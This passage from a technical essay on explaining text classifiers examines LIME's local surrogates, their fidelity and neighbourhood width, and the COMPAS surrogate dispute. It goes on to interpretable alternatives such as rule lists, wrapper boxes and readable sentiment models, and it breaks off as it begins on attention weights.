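where D is a distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. For text, D is the cosine distance between the two rows of ones and zeros. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this depends only on t, the share of distinct words that LIME has deleted. In the standard program the weight works out as

exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))²/(2ν²))

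with a default width ν of 0.25. (The two formulas agree if σ² = 2ν².)

These weights fall slowly for a method described as local. A copy missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing nine-tenths has 0.02. In a review of thirty distinct words, copies missing at most three words receive only about a fifth of the total weight. LIME therefore fits its linear surrogate mostly to copies with many words missing.

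### A surrogate for "not good"

Suppose a black box outputs 1 (positive) if a text contains "good" and lacks "not", and 0 (negative) otherwise. The text "not good" has four versions, since each word can be kept or removed, so an analyst can fit a linear surrogate by hand, giving every version equal weight.

The average output is 0.5 for the two versions with "good" and 0 for the two without it, so the coefficient of "good" is +0.5. The average is 0 with "not" and 0.5 without it, so the coefficient of "not" is −0.5. An intercept of 0.25 makes the average prediction match the average output.

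| Version | Black box | Surrogate | Surrogate's label with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0 | 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.25 | negative |
| good | 1 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | positive |
| not | 0 | 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 | negative |
| (empty) | 0 | 0.25 | negative |

The surrogate gets all four labels right, but its coefficients add half a point for "good" and subtract half a point for "not", whatever else the text contains. In the black box, "good" adds a full point when "not" is absent and nothing when it is present. Deleting "good" from "not good" therefore doesn't change the black box's score, yet the explanation of that text gives "good" a coefficient of +0.5. The surrogate represents a joint condition as a sum, but an exact formula for the black box needs a product: good − (good × not), where each word is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

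LIME's weights change the surrogate. If each version appears once, the full text has a weight of 1, each one-word version 0.50 and the empty text 0.0003. The intercept is then close to 1, the coefficient of "good" close to 0 and that of "not" close to −1. (LIME samples versions at random, so some appear more often than others and its own figures would differ.) This surrogate correctly predicts the effect of deleting either word from "not good", but it labels the empty text positive, so it now matches only three of the four labels. Despite its lower fidelity, it gives a better account of the original text, though a reader who saw a zero for "good" would not guess that a positive label requires the word.

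Neural sentiment classifiers learn combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the network DistilBERT and the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time, such as LIME, gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Hiding "never" turns the label negative, so the positive label depends on the two words together. A user who read the scores literally would conclude that the network treats "fails" as a positive word.

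Kang and colleagues used R² to measure how well surrogates predict a model's output when random words are hidden. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the average. They call this faithfulness, but it measures fidelity. The equally weighted surrogate for "not good" scores 0.67, even though all its labels are correct. On long inputs, surrogates with terms for combinations of words did up to 20% better than methods that score words separately.

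*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more samples would close such a gap. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, the fidelity of a sparse linear surrogate, similar to LIME's, levelled off as the number of samples grew, while a surrogate that included combinations of words kept improving. The linear form was therefore what limited fidelity. But the better surrogate needed about 200 terms, far more than the handful of words LIME shows.

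### Recovering words that a classifier is known to use

The 2016 paper tested LIME on classifiers that people could read. Ribeiro and colleagues took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and used 1,600 of each to train a logistic regression and a decision tree, which classifies a text through a series of yes-or-no questions about its words. Neither classifier could use more than ten words for any one review, so the researchers knew exactly which words had mattered. Each explanation method then picked up to ten words per test review, and the researchers measured the share of the classifier's words that it recovered.

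LIME's recall averaged more than 90% for both classifiers and both kinds of review. The main alternative, Parzen, approximated the classifier over the whole dataset with a smooth function and chose the words to which that function was most sensitive. Its recall was low overall, probably because the classifier is hard to approximate well with so many possible words. A greedy method, which repeatedly removed the most influential word until the label changed, did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees. Removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction, just as removing "good" from "not good" makes no difference. LIME does better because it deletes many words at once. The last method picked words at random.

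This is evidence of faithfulness because the researchers compared the explanations with what the classifiers had used, not with anyone's opinion. But the test is fairly lenient. It doesn't penalize extra words, so a method that returned ten words when the classifier had used four could score 100%. It also ignores the sign and size of the coefficients and whether words act together, so the surrogate for "not good" would have perfect recall just by listing both words.

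A more basic limitation is that the researchers knew the right answers only because the classifiers were readable, and a readable classifier can be explained without LIME. Applying the result to a neural network assumes that LIME works equally well on a very different kind of model. The readable classifiers used only the presence of words, which is also all that LIME can describe. A network could also use word order or tone. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the general problem with an example from images. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches in the photograph can explain why.

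"Why Should I Trust You?" reports another test, this time including opaque models. A random quarter of the words counted as untrustworthy, and so did any prediction whose label changed when those words were deleted from the review. A simulated user tried to identify the trustworthy predictions by checking whether deleting the same words from the surrogate changed its prediction. With LIME, the F1 score was between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100 across four kinds of classifier. Parzen scored between 81.7 and 94.3, and the greedy method never exceeded 58.1. For a forest of 1,000 decision trees, which even its makers could not read, LIME beat Parzen by only about two points. The test shows that LIME's surrogates predict the effect of certain deletions well, but it provides no evidence about the computation inside the model.

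The best practical argument for LIME comes from a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME's explanations highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a fresh collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME's explanations to crowd workers, who chose words to delete from the training data, and the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages. This use of LIME doesn't require exact coefficients, because an explanation that merely puts "Posting" near the top of a list is enough to start an investigation.

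### What the mathematics guarantees

Experiments with readable classifiers test only particular cases, so Mardaoui and Garreau worked out in general what LIME's coefficients should be. Their analysis covers LIME's standard program for text, except for the step that limits the explanation to K words.

Their first theorem is that, for a given model, review and neighbourhood width, the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of altered copies grows. This matters because LIME's random deletions can make two runs on the same review give different results.

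The number of copies that guarantees this grows with the ninth power of d, the number of distinct words, and with e^(10/ν²). For a thirty-word review and the default width, that is more than 10^80 copies even without the theorem's constants, while LIME makes 5,000. In practice, LIME does far better than the theorem guarantees. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran it 100 times with default settings on a review of 35 distinct words, the results clustered around the values they had calculated. Repeated runs on neural networks are less consistent. In *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) explained the same labels from the network RoBERTa several times and measured the overlap between the chosen words, where 1 means identical choices. LIME averaged 0.93 on restaurant reviews and 0.81 on longer film reviews.

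LIME's coefficients are sound for linear models. Mardaoui and Garreau assume that the model gives each word a TF-IDF value, which is higher the more often the word occurs in the text and the rarer it is in other texts. The model multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results. LIME's coefficient for a word is then about 1.36 times the word's contribution to that sum. The factor exceeds 1 because the values are scaled to the length of the text, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide neighbourhood, but the results also matched LIME's output at the default width.

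The theory also covers small decision trees. If a model checks for only one word, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. If a model requires several words at once, each of them gets a smaller coefficient and the remaining words get almost 0. With a wide neighbourhood and a long review, the formulas imply coefficients of about 0.5 each for two required words and 0.3 each for three.

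LIME's explanation for the sum of two models is also the sum of its explanations for each. We can use this to calculate how it would explain the "not good" rule in a long review that contains both words. The rule equals "contains good" minus "contains both good and not", so the coefficient of "good" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and that of "not" is −0.5, as in the fit to four versions. LIME still represents the joint condition as a sum of separate word effects, and taking more samples would only make the same two coefficients more precise.

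Mardaoui and Garreau give the example of a tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". By the same arithmetic, "food" gets a coefficient of roughly 0.7 and the other two words get roughly 0.2 each. They find it satisfying that the relevant words get large coefficients and the rest get small ones, and any explanation method should have this property. But a reader cannot tell from these coefficients that "about" has no effect on its own.

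### How the neighbourhood width changes the explanation

All these results take the width ν as given. Mardaoui and Garreau found no principled way to choose it, and changing it can reverse an explanation. In one of their experiments, with the same model and review, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one at widths above 0.2. A user of the default width, 0.25, would conclude that "came" counted in favour of the prediction, while a user who chose a width of about 0.1 would conclude the opposite.

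The "not good" rule shows how the width can have this effect. In a long review, a very wide neighbourhood gives +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "not". At LIME's default width, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give roughly +0.37 and −0.63. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach 0 and −1. Each pair correctly describes the average effect of deleting a word, but across a different collection of texts. Almost all the texts in a narrow neighbourhood still contain "not", so "good" has no effect in them, while a wide neighbourhood includes many texts without "not".

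A narrow neighbourhood keeps the explanation close to the review the user wants to know about, but it gives most of the copies almost no weight, which leaves few to fit the surrogate. The term e^(10/ν²) in the convergence theorem reflects this, since halving the width ν quadruples the exponent. The best width also depends on how sharply the black box's output changes near the review. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a highly non-linear model needs a small width, but that a reasonable value is hard or even impossible to specify when nobody knows the model's shape.

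Users also can't try several widths and keep the one that gives the right answer, because, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out, the true local importance of each feature is unknown in real applications. The paper compared LIME's coefficients on German credit data at two similar widths and found that they could differ greatly. Fidelity can rule out widths at which the surrogate fits badly, but several may fit about equally well.

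Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, gives direct evidence that average fidelity can hide a poor fit near the input. Burger trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features and fitted surrogates around 50 points near the network's decision boundary. The squared difference between the surrogates' and the network's probabilities averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the chosen points. Only 4.3% of the test samples were that close, so the larger errors there barely affected the average. Burger's surrogates weighted all samples equally, whereas LIME's formula is designed to give closer samples more weight. But LIME's default weights for text fall slowly with distance, and in a thirty-word review only about one copy in thirty has just one word removed, so the same problem could easily arise.

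In a test on census records, Burger also varied the sampling, scrambling some or all of the columns in the samples before fitting surrogates with LIME's procedure. The most important feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, while the error on nearby real records hardly changed. Even drawing a fresh sample in the same way changed the top feature in 8% of cases. These were tables of personal data, so the percentages may not apply to reviews. The results do show that surrogates with almost equal fidelity can disagree about which feature mattered most, which is what a user is most likely to ask.

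### Recent tests on neural sentiment models

Lam, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Local Interpretation of Deep Learning Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, applied a variant of LIME to two neural networks that classify the sentiment of restaurant reviews toward a particular aspect, such as the food. Their variant replaces words with similar ones instead of deleting them. The surrogates matched the networks' labels on 95.6% and 97.6% of the altered sentences, which Lam and colleagues take as a measure of faithfulness.

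The figures are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. The networks labelled 71.8% and 88.1% of the altered sentences positive, because the replacements seldom changed the label. A surrogate that always predicted "positive" would have agreed with the networks on those same percentages of sentences. One that predicted the most common label among the altered versions of each original sentence would have done at least as well.

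The second network wrongly labelled the review "The only positive thing about Misoposto is the nice location" as positive. The explanation highlighted "only", "is", "thing" and "location", but readers had expected "positive" and "nice". The network may have relied on odd words, which could be why it was wrong, or the surrogate may have misdescribed the network, and the high average fidelity isn't enough to tell which.

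*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that LIME's weak point is the altered text. Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad", which is out of distribution. LIME-LLM instead uses a language model to fill the gaps with new words, so that the altered text reads naturally. Both methods were tested on 50 film-review sentences that BERT had classified correctly, by measuring the chance that a word two people had marked as important scores higher than an unmarked one. Ordinary LIME scored 0.510, barely better than guessing, and LIME-LLM scored 0.681.

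Agreement with human markings measures plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues describe this as an improvement in fidelity. The low figure for LIME should still worry anyone who expects its highlights to make sense to customers. Fluent replacements also carry sentiment of their own. If "great" becomes "dull", the change in the output reflects both the removal of "great" and the addition of "dull".

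### What "locally faithful" promises

Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful if it corresponds to "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". LIME guarantees very little about faithfulness in the stricter sense, which concerns the process behind an output, because the only information it gets from the model is its outputs. Two classifiers could give the same outputs through different steps, as bubble sort and counting sort do, and LIME would explain them identically, apart from random variation between runs.

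LIME finds the linear surrogate with the best weighted average fit to the altered copies of the review that it sampled. For simple models, the surrogate reliably picks out the words that matter, and for opaque ones it can predict the effect of many deletions. But it is only the best linear fit, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the review. They suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing this to the user. A reader who saw an R² of 0.67 beside the explanation of "not good" would at least know that the surrogate didn't fully match the model.

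"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, says that fidelity over all inputs would imply local fidelity. This is true if the surrogate matches the black box on every input, but Burger's results show that high average fidelity does not guarantee local fidelity. The most important input to check is the review being explained, where the surrogate's prediction can be far from the black box's. An analyst can compare the two without querying the black box again, since it has already produced its prediction for that review.

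Even a surrogate that fits well cannot justify statements such as "the label would have been different without this word". A coefficient averages a word's effect over many texts with words removed, and the effect of deleting that word from the intact review may be larger, smaller or zero. Deleting the word and running the model again would measure that effect directly. Detecting effects that depend on a combination of words takes more queries. A review with thirty distinct words has 435 pairs, so testing every pair would still take far fewer runs than the 5,000 LIME already uses. It would be harder to present the 435 additional numbers readably.

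## The COMPAS dispute and surrogates that use the wrong features

LIME alters a review and runs the classifier again, but many analysts have only a record of past inputs and outputs. They can still fit a surrogate to that record. However, if two features nearly always occur together, the record may not show which one the black box uses. The best-known dispute over this problem concerns COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, but the problem also arises with the words in a review.

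American courts and jails use the COMPAS score to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that COMPAS's 137 questions cover topics including employment, friends' drug use and parents' time in prison, but not race. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now called equivant, keeps the calculation secret, but says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 answers play no part in the risk score. Rudin thinks, based on the published documentation, that people could understand the formula if the company released it, and so that COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, not because it is complicated.

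### How ProPublica modelled the score

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 of them, all scored before trial. The regression predicted whether COMPAS had rated a person medium or high risk instead of low. Its inputs were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person was charged with a new crime in the following two years.

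This model has the same form as the word counter for film reviews. The constant, −1.526, corresponds to a 17.9% probability of a medium or high rating for a white man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and was not charged again. The weight for black defendants, 0.477, raises the probability to 25.9% for a black man who is otherwise the same. ProPublica's best-known figure, that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, comes from this increase. The percentage depends on the starting probability. For men with five prior offences, the same weight raises the probability from 45% to 57%, a relative increase of only about a quarter.

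ProPublica also compared error rates, which required no surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants medium or high risk, but only 23% of the white ones. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that a difference in average scores does not by itself make a test biased. In their analysis, white and black defendants with the same rating were arrested again at similar rates: 73% and 75% of those rated high risk, and 29% and 35% of those rated low risk. Their argument concerns what counts as fair, whereas Rudin's objection concerns what the regression can reveal about the formula inside COMPAS.

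### What the weight on race means

Rudin describes the regression as an explanation model that depended on race, and says ProPublica then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. But a surrogate can match a black box's outputs while using entirely different features. Suppose a risk model uses only age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well with the rule that people will be arrested because they are black, even though the model doesn't use race.

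A large and statistically significant weight in ProPublica's regression is not enough to show that COMPAS uses the feature. In ProPublica's table, for example, the weight on being charged with a new crime within two years is 0.686, larger than the weight on race. COMPAS cannot have used this feature, because it calculated the scores before the new charges were filed. The weight is positive because people whose answers led to high scores were also more likely to reoffend.

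The same input also counts in ProPublica's favour, since nobody trying to reconstruct the formula would include a future event. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* states that the aim was "to identify a possible relationship between race and receiving a high score", controlling for other factors. For that purpose it makes sense to compare black and white defendants who later behaved alike. *Machine Bias* also stated that race was not one of the questions. Rudin's charge therefore seems too harsh on the method, though it has some force against the article. Angwin and colleagues wrote that their test "isolated the effect of race". Readers could easily take this to mean that COMPAS would have given a black defendant a lower score had they been white, but the regression cannot show that.

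Even the more modest claim, that age and the other factors do not account for the gap, depends on how the regression represents those factors. ProPublica sorted people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Suppose a score rated everyone under 35 high risk and everyone else low. If 60% of black defendants in the middle band were under 35, but only 45% of white defendants in that band were, a regression on race and age band would give race a positive weight even though the score used only age.

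Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS actually uses age. The company's guide gives a formula that adds up weighted inputs, of which only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. If that formula were exact, the lowest scores at each age should fall on a straight line, because they would belong to people with no earlier record. In Broward County, the lowest scores followed a bent line instead. Rudin and colleagues estimated that the general score falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 up to 50, and 0.021 after that. By these estimates, age alone accounts for a difference of 0.74 points between a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old, whom ProPublica put in the same age band, but only 0.11 points between a 24-year-old and a 26-year-old, whom it put in different bands.

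After subtracting their estimate of the age component, Rudin and colleagues found no need to assume that race affects the score, beyond its correlation with a defendant's age and past offences. They rightly say only that COMPAS does "not necessarily" depend on race. Their reconstruction is a partial model of a secret formula, and they say that nobody outside the company can verify it. They lacked defendants' answers to the 22 questions on work, education and drug use that feed into the general score. Those questions could explain some of the racial gap. A founder of Northpointe told Angwin and colleagues that it is hard to build a score without items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness. Black defendants would then get higher scores because of the questions about jobs. That could still be unjust, but the remedy would be to drop or defend those questions, not to look for a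 hidden use of race.

Critics can make unverified assumptions too. In an earlier version of the same paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrote that ProPublica had "assumed linearity in age", but ProPublica used age bands, which do not assume linearity. The 2020 version says only that ProPublica assumed a specific form for age. The company replied that its guide had given a "clearly informal description" of the formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, and take it as a sign that COMPAS transforms age before adding it in. They also credit ProPublica with publishing its data and code, without which they could not have found the flaw in its analysis.

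### The right labels from the wrong word

It is easier to see how a surrogate can go wrong when we know the black box's rule. Suppose a black box marks a review negative if it contains "refund" and positive otherwise. An analyst who doesn't know the rule fits a surrogate that marks a review negative if it contains "broken". The two words usually occur together, because customers who receive something broken ask for their money back. The table shows the labels for 1,000 reviews, before and after someone deletes "broken" from all of them.

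| Words in the review | Reviews | Black box | Surrogate | Black box without "broken" | Surrogate without "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 190 | negative | negative | negative | positive |
| only "refund" | 5 | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| only "broken" | 5 | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| neither | 800 | positive | positive | positive | positive |

The surrogate agrees with the black box on 990 of the 1,000 original reviews, so its fidelity is 99%, or 0.94 when measured by R². Deleting "broken" from the 190 reviews that contain both words changes the surrogate's label on all of them but never changes the black box's. Across all 1,000 edited reviews, agreement falls to 80.5%, the same as for a surrogate that labels every review positive.

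Only ten of the original reviews distinguish the two rules. If the analyst had fitted the surrogate to a random hundred of the reviews, the sample would have had about a one in three chance of containing none of those ten. "Refund" and "broken" would then fit the sample equally well, and the choice between them would be arbitrary. More data would help if "refund" is among the features the surrogate can use. If it isn't, the surrogate will use "broken" however many reviews the analyst collects. ProPublica was in a similar position because it lacked the answers to most of the questionnaire but had each defendant's race.

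With access to the black box, LIME could test altered copies that separate the two words, and it would give nearly all the weight to "refund". ProPublica had only a list of past scores, so it could not change one answer on a form and see what happened to the score.

The mistake matters to anyone who acts on the explanation. A shop that trusted the surrogate might spend money on sturdier packaging to improve its ratings, but the black box would still mark reviews negative for mentioning a refund, even when they praised how quickly the refund arrived.

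### Whether explanations must be wrong

Rudin also argues more generally that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to the original model, it would equal that model, so people could use it instead, and the original would have been interpretable all along. Any explanation of a true black box must therefore be inaccurate for some inputs. Rudin adds that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and people who cannot tell which ones are wrong should trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

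This argument works for surrogates meant to replace the whole model. A readable surrogate that agreed with the black box on every input could replace it. But the surrogate still might not be faithful, since two programs can produce the same outputs by different steps, as the two sorting methods do. Rudin conflates the two standards here, although she clearly separates them elsewhere in the paper.

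The figure of one explanation in ten also makes surrogates look better than they are. An analyst who has the black box's label for a review can see when the surrogate disagrees and throw that explanation away. In the "refund" example, this would remove ten reviews. The surrogate gives the wrong reason for all of the other 990, but the labels match, so the analyst has no warning.

The natural reply to Rudin is that an explanation need not be a complete model. A statement can leave out nearly everything about a network and still be exactly true. For example, "Deleting 'not' from this review changes the label to positive" can be true without mentioning any of the network's nine billion parameters, and anyone with access to the classifier can check it.

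Surrogates can also supply true statements, if people word them carefully. It is correct to say that 190 of the 195 reviews that the black box marked negative contained "broken", which summarizes what tends to go with a negative label in this set of reviews. It is false to say that the black box marked them negative because they contained "broken", since that is a claim about what would happen if somebody changed the text.

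Rudin accepts most of this and proposes to call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica's regression would be much less open to objection under that name, because Black defendants did receive higher scores than white defendants who were similar on the listed factors, with age compared only in bands. The new name would not settle everything, because some short statements do describe how a model works. For example, "The label depends on 'refund' and not on 'broken'" is a claim about the black box itself, and the deletions in the table support it. An explanation of a black box can therefore be correct, but it has to claim less than a surrogate seems to offer, and the analyst needs evidence for the particular claim.

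### A good copy can be a poor guide to the world

People sometimes fit a surrogate to a network because they want to learn about the subject, not the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows why this is risky. The paper defines a linearity score for a network f as

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where g is the linear model that best matches the network's outputs. E[…] is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance of the network's outputs. The score is the R² of the surrogate measured against the network, so it is a measure of fidelity.

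On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate scored 0.92 for how closely it matched the network's predictions. The network predicted the real costs with an R² of 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained directly on those costs reached 0.78, and the surrogate reached only 0.67, despite having the same form as the ordinary linear model. The network's advantage over a linear model came from the non-linear part of what it had learned, which a linear surrogate has to leave out. The surrogate also learned from the network's predictions instead of the real costs, so it copied some of the network's errors.

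The gap of 0.11 is surprisingly large. If both linear models were fitted by least squares to the same people's data and scored on that data, a gap that size would mean that a simple linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. A well-trained network would seldom miss such an easy improvement. Eshbaugh also gives only one figure for each model on this dataset, with no range over repeated runs. The exact numbers therefore deserve less weight than the direction of the result. The direction is not in doubt, because on the data used for fitting, a surrogate can never predict the real costs better than the linear model fitted to them.

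A second experiment shows that fidelity is little help in predicting when a surrogate will be accurate. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the extremes. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top tenth. The surrogate's errors were clearly larger than the network's in the middle range, but smaller in the top tenth. Someone who knew only the fidelity could not have told which model to use.

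The surrogate can still be a good explanation of the network, since, as Rudin notes, explaining how a model works is different from explaining how the world works. But a hospital or insurer that wants to understand medical costs would do better to fit a linear model to the costs themselves than to rely on the surrogate's weights.

### Rules short enough to memorise

Rudin proposes using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes. For the Broward County data, a program found a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

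Anyone can check whether the list uses race by reading it, without a surrogate. A judge can also see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is, and allow for that. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores this too, but many judges may not know it. Short rules also leave less room for clerical errors. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

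A score with readable rules can still be unfair. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. But a readable model lets people argue about the rules themselves rather than about what the rules might be.

The case for this approach depends on interpretable models being accurate enough, and Rudin argues they usually are for structured data such as criminal records. She proposes that organisations not deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Text such as a review is harder for interpretable models, because its meaning depends on how the words fit together.

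### Readable models for reviews

*Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict a product's star rating from the text of an Amazon review. The data covered four product categories with 10,000 reviews each, divided equally among the five ratings, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The most readable model was VADER, a hand-made list of sentiment words with a few rules. The least readable was a version of BERT already trained on product reviews. The logistic regression and the small neural network in this table both used TF-IDF values.

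| Accuracy (%) | VADER | Logistic regression | Small neural network | BERT | Logistic regression with BERT's rating added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 28.8 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 53.8 | 53.7 |
| Office products | 31.9 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 59.0 |
| Automotive | 27.9 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| Video games | 24.9 | 50.2 | 51.6 | 53.5 | 54.3 |

BERT beat logistic regression in every category, by about four percentage points on average. The small neural network was barely better than logistic regression overall and did worse on automotive products. Giving up readability can also make a model worse. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats its inputs as independent, scored between 45% and 52% with plain word counts, but between 28% and 36% with word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words.

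Atrey and colleagues scored each model by combining its number of parameters with 20 experts' ratings of how simple, transparent and explainable it was. A higher score means a less interpretable model. VADER scored 0.20, logistic regression 0.22, the neural network 0.57 and BERT 1.00. The parameter count contributes almost nothing except for BERT, which has far more parameters than the rest, so the scores mostly reflect expert opinion. Atrey and colleagues also list logistic regression as having three parameters, although a model that weighs words needs at least one weight for each word. The scale is therefore a doubtful measure of what a person could follow, but the models' accuracies don't depend on it.

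Logistic regression with BERT's rating as an extra input, shown in the last column of the table, was the best or close to the best model in every category, so it looks like a good compromise. But people can understand only part of the model, because they can see how much weight it puts on BERT's rating but not how BERT produced that rating.

A gap of four points might be acceptable in exchange for a model that people can read. The gap is larger on other text, such as the Nepali tweets, where Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than any word-counting model. BERT dates from 2018, and Atrey and colleagues removed punctuation and common words from the reviews, which may have hurt BERT more than a model that ignores word order, so their result probably understates how much accuracy a user would lose today by choosing logistic regression. Under Rudin's proposed rule, a company could often justify a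 black box for text by pointing to its accuracy, which it could not do for recidivism.

### Keeping the network and replacing its last step

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, try to keep most of a network's accuracy while making the decision readable. They train a language model as usual, then feed the numbers it computes for each text just before its final step to a simple classifier, which makes the decision. One version, nearest neighbours, finds the training examples whose numbers are most similar to those of the new text, takes a majority vote of their labels, and presents those examples as the explanation.

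This explanation is faithful by construction to the new classifier, provided that it shows all the voters. Su and colleagues say that it does not explain the original network, whose predictions can differ. They avoid the problem of the "refund" surrogate by letting the readable classifier make the decisions instead of imitating another model's.

The method was tested on toxic statements and language inference, not on sentiment. With three language models, nearest neighbours stayed within 1% of the original network's accuracy on both tasks. Decision trees also preserved overall accuracy, but with two of the three language models they caught about 10% and 12% fewer of the toxic statements. This drop barely shows in overall accuracy because most of the statements were harmless.

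The method shows which training examples voted for a label, but not why the network placed two texts close together. A complaint about a refund might be near other complaints because of its subject, its tone or its length. The method also does not show what would have changed the label. When the nearest examples are removed, the next nearest take their place, so the label can stay the same without the examples that decided it. With one of the language models, Su and colleagues had to remove a median of 211 training examples to change the label of a toxic or harmless statement.

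### Why "problems" predicts praise

Even a model that people can read completely may not make sense to them. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained logistic regressions to separate one-star from five-star Amazon reviews in five product categories. Each learned from 200,000 reviews and reached an F1 score of at least 0.90. (Separating the two extremes is much easier than predicting all five ratings, which is why these simple models did so much better than those of Atrey and colleagues.)

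Some of the weights looked backwards but reflected sound patterns in how people write reviews. "Problems" counted towards a positive label because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". In reviews of automotive products, "fit" counted towards a negative label because people expect a car part to fit and mainly mention it when it doesn't. Since the model adds up the weights of single words, the weight on "problems" has to reflect how people use the word on average.

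Qu and colleagues showed such words to 300 people and asked whether each one indicated positive or negative sentiment. They chose only words whose direction was puzzling or unclear and whose removal made the classifier significantly less accurate. Without any help, participants were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Only 25% of their answers were both right about the direction and right that the system should treat the word as strong evidence.

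The weight on "problems" is a faithful explanation because it is the number the model adds to its total. It is also implausible, but a developer who deleted it as an obvious mistake would make the classifier worse. In the pneumonia model, by contrast, the strange effect of asthma was a real warning. Nobody could tell these cases apart by looking at the weights, since each model had correctly learned a pattern in its data. The cases differ in how the pattern arose and what people plan to do with the prediction.

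Qu and colleagues therefore gave some participants more information about the training data. A pie chart showing how many positive and negative reviews contained the word helped them judge its direction correctly. But they did not find the chart significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no tool at all, and they struggled to think of situations in which someone would use the word that way. Common phrases from the reviews, such as "no more problems", helped them think of such situations. Participants did best when they saw the chart with either phrases or whole reviews, but they were still no more confident in their answers than people who had been guessing.

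## Attention weights as explanations of sentiment classifiers

Like logistic regression, many neural classifiers have a weight for every word. They compute these weights on the way to a label, using a component called attention. Attention weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so a program can display a review as a heat map, with each word shaded by its weight. The weights come from the model itself rather than from a surrogate, so many researchers treated attention as a built-in explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote a 2016 paper that called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and admit that one of them had presented it in much the same way.

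### A weighted average of word representations

In the classifiers that started the debate, an encoder first turns each word into a list of numbers, called its representation. A small scoring function gives each representation a score u, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into weights:

α_t = exp(u_t) / Σ exp(u_j)

The model multiplies each representation h_t by its weight α_t and adds up the results. The sum, Σ α_t h_t, is a single list of numbers for the whole text, which a final linear step converts into a score for the label.

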